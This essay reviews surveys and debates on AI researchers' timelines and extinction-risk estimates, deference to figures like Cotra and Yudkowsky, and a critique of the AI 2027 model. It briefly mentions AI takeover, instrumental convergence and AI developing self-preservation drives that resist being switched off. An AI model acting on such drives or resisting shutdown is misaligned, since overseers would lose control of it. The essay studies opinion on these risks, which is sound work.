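UCL's researchers avoided suggesting extinction to respondents by asking only "What worries you most about AI?". Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the 3,718 answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1% and existential risk in 3.4%. The share mentioning existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

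Karanam concludes that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about, but her categories count related fears separately. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, advanced AI in 2.0%, unspecified safety fears in 1.6% and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could fall under several headings. This is still a small minority, and the low response rate makes the figure uncertain.

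In the UCL survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk, whereas 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%. Question wording could explain nearly all of this difference. A researcher who expects deepfakes to damage every election, and gives extinction a 10% chance, may well think of deepfakes first. AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities when they rated a list of scenarios. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, whereas 46% felt the same about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The UCL survey does show that extinction isn't the first risk most researchers think of, and a median of 10% doesn't imply otherwise. Newspapers that report that median as the profession's great fear are exaggerating.

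### Laboratory staff

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asked both questions of a representative sample of staff at the frontier laboratories. AI Impacts thinks these staff are probably under-represented in its sample because the companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws names from. Bensinger's survey included a few people at OpenAI, whose median answer was 26%, but they researched long-term AI topics, and the company was then much smaller.

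Interviews are an alternative to surveys. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, who disagreed about the timing and danger of AI that improves itself, and about whether an "intelligence explosion" is possible. Palisade Research interviewed 22 current and former laboratory staff and had published 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the people who agreed to appear were mostly those with something to say, so the interviews don't show how many of their colleagues would put the chance at 1%.

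### A gap that nobody transmitted

Suppose that a safety summit invites people at random from among the researchers who already think the risk is at least 10%, and that nobody there changes anyone's mind. These researchers are the top 51% of AI Impacts' December 2024 sample. Their median is therefore the answer that about a quarter of the whole sample reached or exceeded, which is 25%. The median at the actual summit was also 25%.

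The real summit didn't recruit this way, and its question was different. But the calculation shows that recruitment alone can produce a gap of this size. The table would look the same if the attendees had started with everyone else's views and moved to 25% because of one another's posts, or because of evidence that other researchers had ignored.

The Harvard audience that arrived with a median of about 50% is an extreme example of recruitment. Its median was twice that of the summit's leaders, though most of its members had probably thought far less about the subject. People who chose to attend an evening event about AI and extinction apparently differed more from AI researchers than career safety leaders do.

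Medians can still show how widespread a belief is, and here they count against the idea that only the communities hold it. About 390 of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' risk questions in December 2024 put the risk at 25% or more, which is more than six times the number who answered the summit's survey. Some of them presumably read the same blogs as the summit's attendees, but so few respondents took a special interest in the subject that most of the 390 can't be active members of the communities. They may have judged the evidence for themselves, or they may have picked up a fear that had spread well beyond its original circle. Karanam favours something like the second explanation, and thinks the language of existential risk has grown from a niche ideology in Silicon Valley into a mainstream way of talking about AI.

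For the same reason, a shrinking gap wouldn't show that outsiders had independently confirmed the community's view. The researchers' median risk estimate rose from 5% to 10% while their forecast date for human-level machines moved closer, as we would expect if the evidence supported the community's view. But the estimate would also have risen if the community's arguments had become better known after 2022. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' extinction question. Their estimate of 10% matches the human median from December 2024, but the models learned about the subject from what people had written, so their agreement adds almost no support for that figure.

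## Whether the two beliefs come together in the same person

The summit's leaders gave earlier dates and higher risk estimates than AI researchers did, but that could be true even if the two answers were unrelated among the leaders themselves. To find out whether the people with the shortest timelines are also the most worried, we need each person's answers to both questions, and very few surveys have published such data.

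Among the 59 people the summit's organisers surveyed, the correlation between the year by which a person gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving and their risk estimate was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher risk estimates. Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to zero.

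### A weak link among the leaders

The extra time that shorter timelines leave for a catastrophe can't account for much of this correlation. The risk question ran to 2100 and nobody put their 50% year later than 2045, so even the latest dates left decades for something to go wrong.

Some of the leaders may worry about a short timeline because it leaves less time to prepare. One forecaster, writing on LessWrong and the EA Forum, noticed that earlier surveys hadn't asked how risk depends on when AGI arrives, and published a personal estimate. The forecaster put the chance of existential catastrophe at 55% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 50% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060, and 45% if it arrives later. The forecaster's overall estimate was about 50%, which implies roughly 60% if AGI arrives before 2030.

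On these figures, bringing AGI forward by a year adds well under one percentage point to the risk. The link in the summit's data is steeper. The middle half of its dates span five years, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years, and the risk estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points. With a correlation of −0.25, each year earlier goes with about 1.5 points more risk. So on this forecaster's figures, the argument about preparation time explains less than half of the link, although the correlation is so uncertain that the true share could be almost anything.

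Others in the same discussion thought timing mattered more. One commenter had often said that humanity would probably be fine if Cotra's and Christiano's longer timelines were right, but when they filled in the numbers, their risk estimates for AI arriving late were higher than you would expect from that remark. People may overstate in conversation how much of their worry depends on when AI arrives.

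The correlation could also come from differences between schools of thought at the summit, if one school expects AGI early and is especially pessimistic. The organisers didn't publish the answers by school, so outsiders can't check this.

But the summit's narrow range of dates may have weakened the link. If dates in a wider population varied twice as much and had the same effect on worry, the correlation would be about −0.46. Risk estimates are also noisy. In October 2022, a researcher surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum. On average, the readers put the chance of catastrophe, if AI is invented, at 42%, but multiplying out their answers to a series of smaller questions gave 22%. If 40% of the variation in each of two answers is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.24.

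The summit's attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. This split is clearer than the one in risk estimates, perhaps because people who expect AGI later worry more about other things, such as a small group of humans using AI to seize power.

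The 2022 readers' survey points the same way, although it has no published correlation between respondents' catastrophe dates and their risk estimates. Of the 37 people whose answers are public, 11 called themselves experts or marginal experts. These 11 gave an average risk of 52%, against roughly 38% for the others, and a median catastrophe date of 2045, against 2054 for the whole sample. The dates don't reflect AI timelines alone, because someone who thinks disaster would follow AI quickly will give an earlier date than someone with the same AI timeline who expects a slow decline.

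The organiser of that survey also plotted two answers that seemed almost certain to be related, and found essentially no pattern. People who think safe AI will at first be much harder to build than dangerous AI should expect a longer wait before safe AI is easy to build. The organiser suspected that respondents had misread the questions. If they didn't, even regular readers of these sites hold beliefs about AI that are less consistent with each other than the written arguments are.

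In April 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture asked its employees for their timelines and their probability of extinction, and received 23 answers (Conjecture, 2023). That is too few to measure a link of the size found at the summit, because a correlation of 0.3 among 23 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.13 to 0.63.

### Nine statements for AI researchers

Everyone in these surveys belongs to the communities or reads their websites. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to providing individual data on a wider group. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who had worked in machine learning or published on it, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of the addresses came from papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, but most of the safety researchers who replied came from ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that also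 funded the survey.

Respondents first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human interests reliably), scalable oversight (keeping control of systems more capable than their overseers), instrumental convergence, and coherent extrapolated volition. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and had thought longer.

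They then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Field had drawn the statements from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates put standard arguments about AI risk to AI researchers. These are the average first ratings for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Everyone |
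|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 2.98 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.54 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| We can always just turn off badly behaved AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 |

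Safety researchers gave more worried answers than the other groups on every question, and they were also the least likely to think that AGI is far away. This pattern does not hold between academics and industry staff. Industry staff were slightly less likely than academics to call AGI too distant, but more likely to call the risks overstated.

None of these questions was about when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, and the paper reports no P(doom) or expected date for anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field as showing that experts disagree on P(doom) partly because some have been exposed to safety arguments more than others. The nine statements do measure something close to worry, but a 3 out of 5 can't be converted into a probability.

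The paper's "timelines" variable is even easier to misread. It records when respondents think we *should* build AGI, from "as fast as possible" to "never". A respondent who expects AGI in 2028 and dreads it would probably choose a late option, and so would count as having a long timeline. Unsurprisingly, people who wanted AGI sooner tended to be less worried, but this doesn't show whether people who expect it sooner worry more. The two kinds of timeline were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.09 between wanting AGI soon and agreeing that it is too far away to worry about.

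### How many safety researchers answered

The paper reports a sample of 111 people, including ten safety researchers, but its percentages don't fit those numbers. In a chart of preferred timelines, 25% of safety researchers chose one option and 75% another, which is possible with eight people but not with ten. The other groups' percentages fit 57 academics, 14 industry staff and seven others. With the eight safety researchers, that makes 86 people, and the overall percentages fit that total too. Field mentions that 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey, so the chart probably covers only those who got that far, with group sizes calculated as if all 111 had.

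An even smaller group of safety researchers rated the nine statements. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), so there were seven of them among the roughly 83 people who gave ratings.

One person's answer can change an average of seven people a lot. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1 to "catastrophic risks are generally overstated", the average would have been 2.14 instead of 1.57. The safety researchers in this sample were almost certainly more worried than the academics, since a gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale is too big for one or two people to have caused. But the averages are weak evidence of how safety researchers in general differ from others, especially as most of the safety researchers in the sample were on the same fellowship.

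Seven people also can't create much of a correlation in a sample of 83. As in the imaginary survey of 200 people, the gap between groups contributes the product of the two groups' shares and the two gaps, here in standard deviations of the whole sample. On "too far away", the other 76 respondents averaged about 3.08, which puts the safety researchers 0.94 standard deviations below them. On "overstated" the gap is 1.43. The contribution is therefore

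0.084 × 0.916 × 0.94 × 1.43 = 0.10.

If safety researchers were 9% of the sample, as the paper reports, and we round the gaps to 1.0 and 1.4, the result is still less than 0.12.

The correlation between the two statements is 0.33, according to an appendix to Field's paper. Without the gap between safety researchers and everybody else, it would be about 0.26, so the gap accounts for less than a third of it. Among people who build AI systems for a living and have never worked on safety, the two views modestly tend to go together.

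The correlation would be different in a sample with more community members. If half of the respondents had been safety researchers, with the same answers within each group, it would have been about 0.45.

The correlation of 0.33 is a poor measure of the link between expected AGI dates and beliefs about risk. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a belief about dates with a belief about worry, so people who aren't worried have a reason to agree with it whatever date they expect. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks preparation will take 50 years would disagree. The two statements are also both sceptical, and some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them, which by itself would create a positive correlation. The true correlation between dates and risk among these researchers could easily be weaker than 0.33, and with 83 people the measured figure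 has a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.51.

### Are there two camps?

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. People who think AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tend to think the risks are overstated and that we can switch off a misbehaving system. People who expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tend to think researchers should be concerned.

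If this is right, timelines and risk estimates might go together because people adopt them as a package rather than one at a time. But correlations between beliefs don't show that people divide into two camps. The correlations would look the same if people were spread along a line from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle. Most of the averages for the whole sample are in fact close to 3.

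At least 20% of respondents also mixed the two views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Perhaps they thought the danger was real but people talk about it too much. Industry staff were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to say that safety work wastes time. AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey had a similar result. About 68% of those researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

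### Does reading make people worry?

According to Field, the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety, so scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. This matters for shared membership because familiarity with AI safety terms roughly indicates whether a person has been reading what the communities read.

Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 77% knew at most the name of coherent extrapolated volition. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

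The link between familiarity and worry was weak, although the paper calls it strong. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is only just distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Some of the differences in percentages look larger. Of the roughly 20 people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% (three people) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers agreed, as their average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have done so. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 (23%) agreed, and 13 people are too few to establish that this rate is lower than 41%.

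If the link is real, it may be because reading about safety persuades people, which is the explanation Field favours. The survey tested this directly by having respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why alignment is hard. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about technology in general. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, a control, was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

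Respondents became slightly more worried after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages barely differed in their effects. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Several readers rejected the arguments for reasons that more reading might not have changed. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another compared it with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. A respondent who wrote elsewhere that neural networks can never produce AGI was disagreeing with a premise and probably already knew the argument.

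The experiment was too small to rule out much. After the reading, 87 people remained, about 22 for each passage. If people's ratings before and after the reading correlate at 0.8, comparing all three warnings with the control would reliably detect only shifts of about half a point or more. Half a point is nearly a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether the risks are overstated, which would be a very large effect for five minutes of reading.

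A longer conversation may do more. Of the AI researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022, 51% said five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This figure relies on their own memories, there was no comparison group, and the effect could have moved their beliefs in either direction. Some may also have said so out of politeness, since the interviewer cared about the subject.

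Field treats the respondents' reluctance to change their minds as evidence that the two worldviews are robust. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that sceptics simply haven't encountered the arguments. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for their scepticism, sceptics who read a good summary should have changed their views more than they did.

Worry may also lead people to read. A researcher who worries about AI takeover has more reason to read Yudkowsky and learn what coherent extrapolated volition means than one who finds the idea absurd. People do choose which events to attend, and the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was already very worried when it arrived.

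Finally, knowing the vocabulary and worrying about AI may both be signs of belonging to a community. Yudkowsky coined coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, and few people outside his circle and its neighbours use the term, so knowing it shows where someone has been reading and possibly whom they have been talking to. The safety researchers knew these terms well but were less familiar with some of the machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. On this account, people learn the vocabulary and pick up the worry by joining the community, rather than being persuaded by the vocabulary or any particular argument.

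Under this last account, membership passes on both beliefs, so people who know the vocabulary should differ from others on both timelines and risk. In Field's sample, they hardly differed on timelines. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.14 with thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about, and knowing about the alignment problem correlated at −0.09. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for familiarity with instrumental convergence lowers the correlation between "too far away" and "overstated" only from 0.33 to 0.31.

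In this sample, exposure to the communities' ideas explains almost none of the link between the two beliefs. That is some evidence against shared reading as the main cause, at least among AI researchers outside the communities, but it is limited because self-rated familiarity with a single term is a crude measure of exposure. Someone can absorb the view that AI is close and dangerous from podcasts, colleagues and newspapers without encountering the phrase "instrumental convergence", and Field's survey would count that person as unexposed.

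### The calculation that nobody has published

AI Impacts has much better data. Its surveys ask researchers both when they expect human-level machines and how likely they think extinction is. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the main extinction question, and many of them also gave a date for human-level machines. In December 2024 AI Impacts published a new analysis of that survey and released its code, which other researchers could build on. But nobody appears to have published the correlation between respondents' dates and their risk estimates, for this survey or for the LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten reader surveys.

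Older data show that people who expect advanced AI soon don't always worry about it. AI Impacts describes a set of interviews in which Alexander Kruel asked AI experts when machines would be roughly as good as humans at science and engineering, and how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Among the 20 who gave full numerical answers on dates, the median 50% year was 2035, two years later than the summit's leaders would say in 2026. Most of the interviewees found extinction implausible. These experts either hadn't heard the arguments for danger or had heard them, probably from Kruel himself, and weren't convinced.

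Someone could use AI Impacts' survey answers to calculate the correlation separately for researchers who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines and for those who had thought little about them. Few in the second group are likely to have been reading LessWrong, so a link as strong among them as in the first group would count against community membership as the main cause. If the link appeared only in the first group, it could come from the communities or from the thinking, and someone would have to ask those researchers what they had read.

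## Whom people say they defer to, and what they have all read

People can sometimes say where they got a belief, even when their answers to a survey about AI can't show it. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, who writes on the EA Forum, asked users of that site and of LessWrong whom they deferred to about AI timelines. In the post announcing the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), he wrote that he suspected all the community's knowledge of timelines came from perhaps ten people, and that everyone was treating everyone else's estimate as an independent impression.

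### Ninety-one answers

Anyone who saw the post could take part, and 91 people did. They named whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. Some named themselves, meaning that they relied on their own independent impression. "Myself" and Ajeya Cotra were each at least twice as common as any other answer. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy at the time and had written its main report on timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke and a colleague also scored the answers, giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

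These people are not independent sources. Clarke and his colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's report as an Open Philanthropy cluster because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions and arguments. They grouped Yudkowsky with MIRI and left Kokotajlo on his own. If the errors of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, someone who names all three has the equivalent of only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.7), or 1.25, independent opinions.

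Cotra has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, because they understand the arguments as well as she does and have much more practical experience with the newest AI systems. That is a good reason, but anyone who still defers to Cotra is now partly deferring to METR. Kokotajlo's group also gave a METR report as the main reason for its latest dates, so two sources that Clarke could reasonably count separately in 2022 now share some of their evidence.

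"Myself" is the hardest answer to interpret. Clarke had expected fewer people to give it, and thought people with their own views might have been keener to respond because having one is considered cool. Another user thought that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own, and suggested describing the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. A LessWrong user who had filled in the form wondered whether they had been too eager to claim an independent view. They wrote that they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Even when they thought they were working things out alone, they felt the influence of Cotra's estimate of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years.

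Respondents put less weight than Clarke expected on sources outside the community, such as the AI Impacts surveys and the forecasting website Metaculus. He approved, because many AI researchers had given AI Impacts inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job. Compared with these respondents, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

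One commenter on Clarke's post described the opposite habit, which they called anti-deference. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that today's AI can't lead to AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people there may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. It is reasonable to ignore someone if his arguments are bad, but his disagreement is no reason to move further from his view.

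The survey's respondents chose to answer a post about deference, so they may have thought about the subject more than most members. The survey also didn't ask how much weight they gave each person they named, or why they trusted that person.

### Ten people counted as a hundred

Clarke's main worry was overconfidence. A student who hears "about 2040" from twenty acquaintances may not realise that eighteen of them got it from Cotra, and so change her mind too little when a surprising new model comes out. Clarke thought it useful for different groups to plan for different dates, but he expected people who talk mostly to one another to settle on similar timelines for no good reason.

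He proposed that people who report a timeline also say whom they are deferring to and how. For example, someone who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework should say so and add that they haven't checked its assumptions, and someone who has no view and doesn't know whom to trust should say that. He also wanted people to ask others how they reached their timelines, and suspected that discussions of P(doom) would benefit from the same habit.

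Labels can't remove every kind of dependence. A commenter pointed out that people who hear a technical argument may think they are responding to its content when they are really trusting the person who made it. Clarke replied that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference. That is right by his definition, but friends also filter the arguments people hear by passing on the ones they find convincing, and this can mislead even someone who defers to nobody. For example, there might be five arguments for AI arriving soon and five for it arriving late, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts at 50% for "soon" and hears all ten should stay there. If her friends pass on all five arguments for "soon" but only one for "late", she will reach 84% even if she weighs each argument correctly.

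In January 2023, a sceptical member of the EA Forum made a similar complaint about estimates of extinction risk. One of his reasons for doubting figures such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 was that selection affects which arguments people discover and which they spread. He still thought the risk was important.

A few people have followed Clarke's advice. One commenter under his post listed the people who had recently changed their mind about timelines, in both directions. Cotra's statement about METR is another example. In a later EA Forum discussion about how uncertain timelines should be, a participant gave a 25% chance of AI fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They said they usually state probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's views into account made their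 distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later. They said they couldn't fully separate their own views from other people's, because their own came from talking to many different people.

This practice helps only readers who know about it. If one forecaster publishes an independent impression and another publishes an estimate that already takes the first one's view into account, a reader who averages them will count the first forecaster's evidence twice.

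The habit doesn't seem to have spread far. One commenter on Clarke's post spent a year asking people whom they were deferring to and rarely got an answer. The same commenter recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them, and those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. So more than a dozen people were repeating one person's opinion, though that person had good inside information.

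### Which way deference pushes

Community members have disagreed about whether deference makes timelines shorter. When Cotra's median was still about 2055, one person criticised a forecaster for calling timelines of more than twenty years "long". The critic wrote that this suggested a consensus when there was almost no solid public defence of shorter timelines, and that it risked an information cascade.

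The forecaster agreed that cascades were a big problem but thought they made timelines longer. In a poll in one of the forecaster's earlier posts, the timelines people gave as their independent impressions were notably shorter than those they gave after allowing for other people's views. People who expected AI within 15 years also often kept quiet, partly because they thought their reasons could be dangerous to publish and partly because short timelines sounded crazy to outsiders. The two agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

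Both could have been right, because deference moves people towards whomever they listen to. Suppose someone whose independent impression is 2030 gives equal weight to outside researchers who say 2060, and ends up at 2045. Someone else starts at 2060, gives equal weight to friends in Berkeley who say 2030, and also ends up at 2045. Deference lengthened the first person's timelines and shortened the second's, so they give the same answer even though their independent impressions differ by thirty years. The forecaster's poll is weak evidence about how common either case is, since readers of a post arguing for short timelines were probably unusual.

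Another member thought timelines had become a political dividing line within the AI safety community. This member wrote that people who expect AGI in two years and think they will probably die find it hard to discuss the question calmly, and that fear spreads and grows within the group. The comment was a reply to a sceptic who was surprised to seem alone in making what they considered an obvious point. The sceptic agreed, and regretted having written so combatively. Neither had data, but their exchange suggests that by then some members felt more pressure to expect AI soon than to expect it late.

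### The argument over Yudkowsky

In 2022, members also argued about whom to defer to on risk. In April, Yudkowsky wrote in *Death with Dignity* that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Two months later, Ben Garfinkel (2022), who studies AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel took AI risk very seriously himself, but he worried that people, especially new members, were more frightened than they needed to be because they deferred to Yudkowsky or to others who deferred to him.

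His evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code and take over the world without needing much computing power. He thought economic output could then plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Modern AI has depended on enormous computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

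These predictions also show that one influential person, Yudkowsky, had a short timeline before he feared misaligned AI. In 2001 he expected advanced AI within a decade and was trying to build it, partly to protect humanity from nanotechnology. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's later writing about his early mistakes mostly explains why he took so long to become extremely worried about misaligned AI. Yudkowsky didn't get this fear from a community that already held it. The order doesn't show that his timeline caused the fear, since he says he had overlooked how difficult alignment would be.

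Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that anyone with original ideas in a new field will have a mixed record, while people who make few bold claims have few failures to list. A forecaster who reports estimates already adjusted towards other people's will also seem more reliable than one who reports independent impressions, so choosing leaders by their records may mean deferring to people who are deferring to others. Ngo thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, not for choosing exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

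Ngo also argued that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence of his judgement than anything on Garfinkel's list. But the shift is good evidence only if they checked his arguments rather than simply trusting him.

In the replies, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't fully defended his main claim. He had said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked, and he now said he might drop one about the mathematics of rational choice. He still held that deference to Yudkowsky affects many people's views. His best evidence was the reaction to *Death with Dignity*, which had a large effect despite containing no substantial new arguments. He couldn't imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as much effect. The reaction does suggest that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people independently of his arguments,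 but nobody measured readers' risk estimates before and after, so some of it may have been distress or debate rather than a change of belief.

Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of it, because people can be early because they are overconfident. Someone who starts out dismissive and later accepts the idea has at least shown that they can change their mind. His example was Karnofsky, who publicly doubted the case for AI risk, later accepted it, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

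Both sides agreed that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's estimate as it stood. They disagreed about whether to treat him like any other experienced researcher or to give a lot of weight to a less confident version of his views. Among people this careful, deferring to him would raise their risk estimates without making them match his.

### Are the leaders the same on both questions?

Deference can link the two beliefs only if people take both from the same sources, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Clarke asked only about timelines, and nobody appears to have run a similar survey about risk. Yudkowsky was central to the argument about risk, but on timelines respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as him.

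Someone who took a date from Cotra and a risk estimate from Yudkowsky in 2022 would have combined a fairly late date with an extremely high risk. If most members had mixed sources like this, deference would have weakened the link between short timelines and high risk. If they had mostly taken both from one person, it would have strengthened the link, at least if the leaders' own views followed the pattern, as they roughly seem to have done. Kokotajlo had a much shorter timeline than Christiano and is among the most worried, whereas Christiano's 2023 risk estimate of 46%, though high, was far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

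At least one person got both beliefs from the same source. The commenter who listed their influences under Clarke's post had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and found his account of dangerous AI sensible, but had mostly deferred to him because he seemed so much smarter. By 2022, hearing that Yudkowsky and others expected AI soon had also shortened the commenter's timeline. The forecaster Matthew Barnett had lengthened it, so the commenter relied on several people for timelines, though mainly on one for risk.

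### What the shared texts argue

A widely read text can pass on both beliefs, even to readers who would never say they defer to its author. But the best-known texts on timelines differ in what they say about risk.

Cotra's report, circulated in 2020, is almost entirely about dates. She used the human brain and its evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Her median was about 2050, somewhat earlier than the 2059 that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2022 for machines that can do every task, but much later than the dates now common in AI safety. One critic of Open Philanthropy later suspected that funders had treated the weights in Cotra's report as a well-supported default, and so kept timelines two to three times longer than the typical safety researcher's. If the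 critic was right, the most influential text on timelines in the community delayed the community's move to shorter ones.

*Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, forecasts AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is solvable but could easily go wrong in a rush, and he worries at least as much about the United States losing its lead to China. A reader could come away expecting AGI much sooner but fearing espionage rather than extinction. When AI researchers read an extract in the 2025 experiment described earlier, their worries barely changed.

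*AI 2027* argues for both beliefs. Scott Alexander wrote its story, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then either kills everyone or doesn't, depending on what governments do. *AI 2027* probably reached far more people than the others did. The team reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website, 166,000 had watched one interview about it, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A video about it later had millions of views.

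The scenario's authors should not be counted as independent forecasts of 2027, because the date mostly reflects Kokotajlo's earlier estimate. His median was 2027 when the team began writing, but by publication it was 2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. One author later explained that changing the date to 2028 would have meant a lot of work on a nearly finished draft. The team had used Kokotajlo's median because the scenario was supposed to represent his view, and the others thought 2027 plausible enough and had few strong disagreements with him. The team also thanked hundreds of reviewers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some had seen only parts of the text.

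### Checking the model behind AI 2027

For more than two months after AI 2027 was published, most readers had to take its forecasting model on trust. Then titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The physicist had been happy to ignore the scenario, but it kept spreading.

The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods starts with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes, and assumes that this length first doubles in 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to an exponential version, in which every later doubling also takes 4.5 months, and about 40% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then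 sped up both versions to allow for AI's help with research.

titotal objected most strongly to the 10%. The doubling times are 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The length of task therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever it was at the start. One of the authors thought that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person a month and a half. In working hours, this is about ten doublings from 15 minutes, which take 45 months at a constant rate and 29 months if they speed up. Starting from 15 *nanoseconds* would add about 36 doublings. At a constant rate the whole climb would then take about 17 years, but with the 10% rule it would still take less than 45 months. A Reddit user who ran the full model from 15 nanoseconds found that the likeliest date for a superhuman coder was still 2026,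 with a median of 2035.

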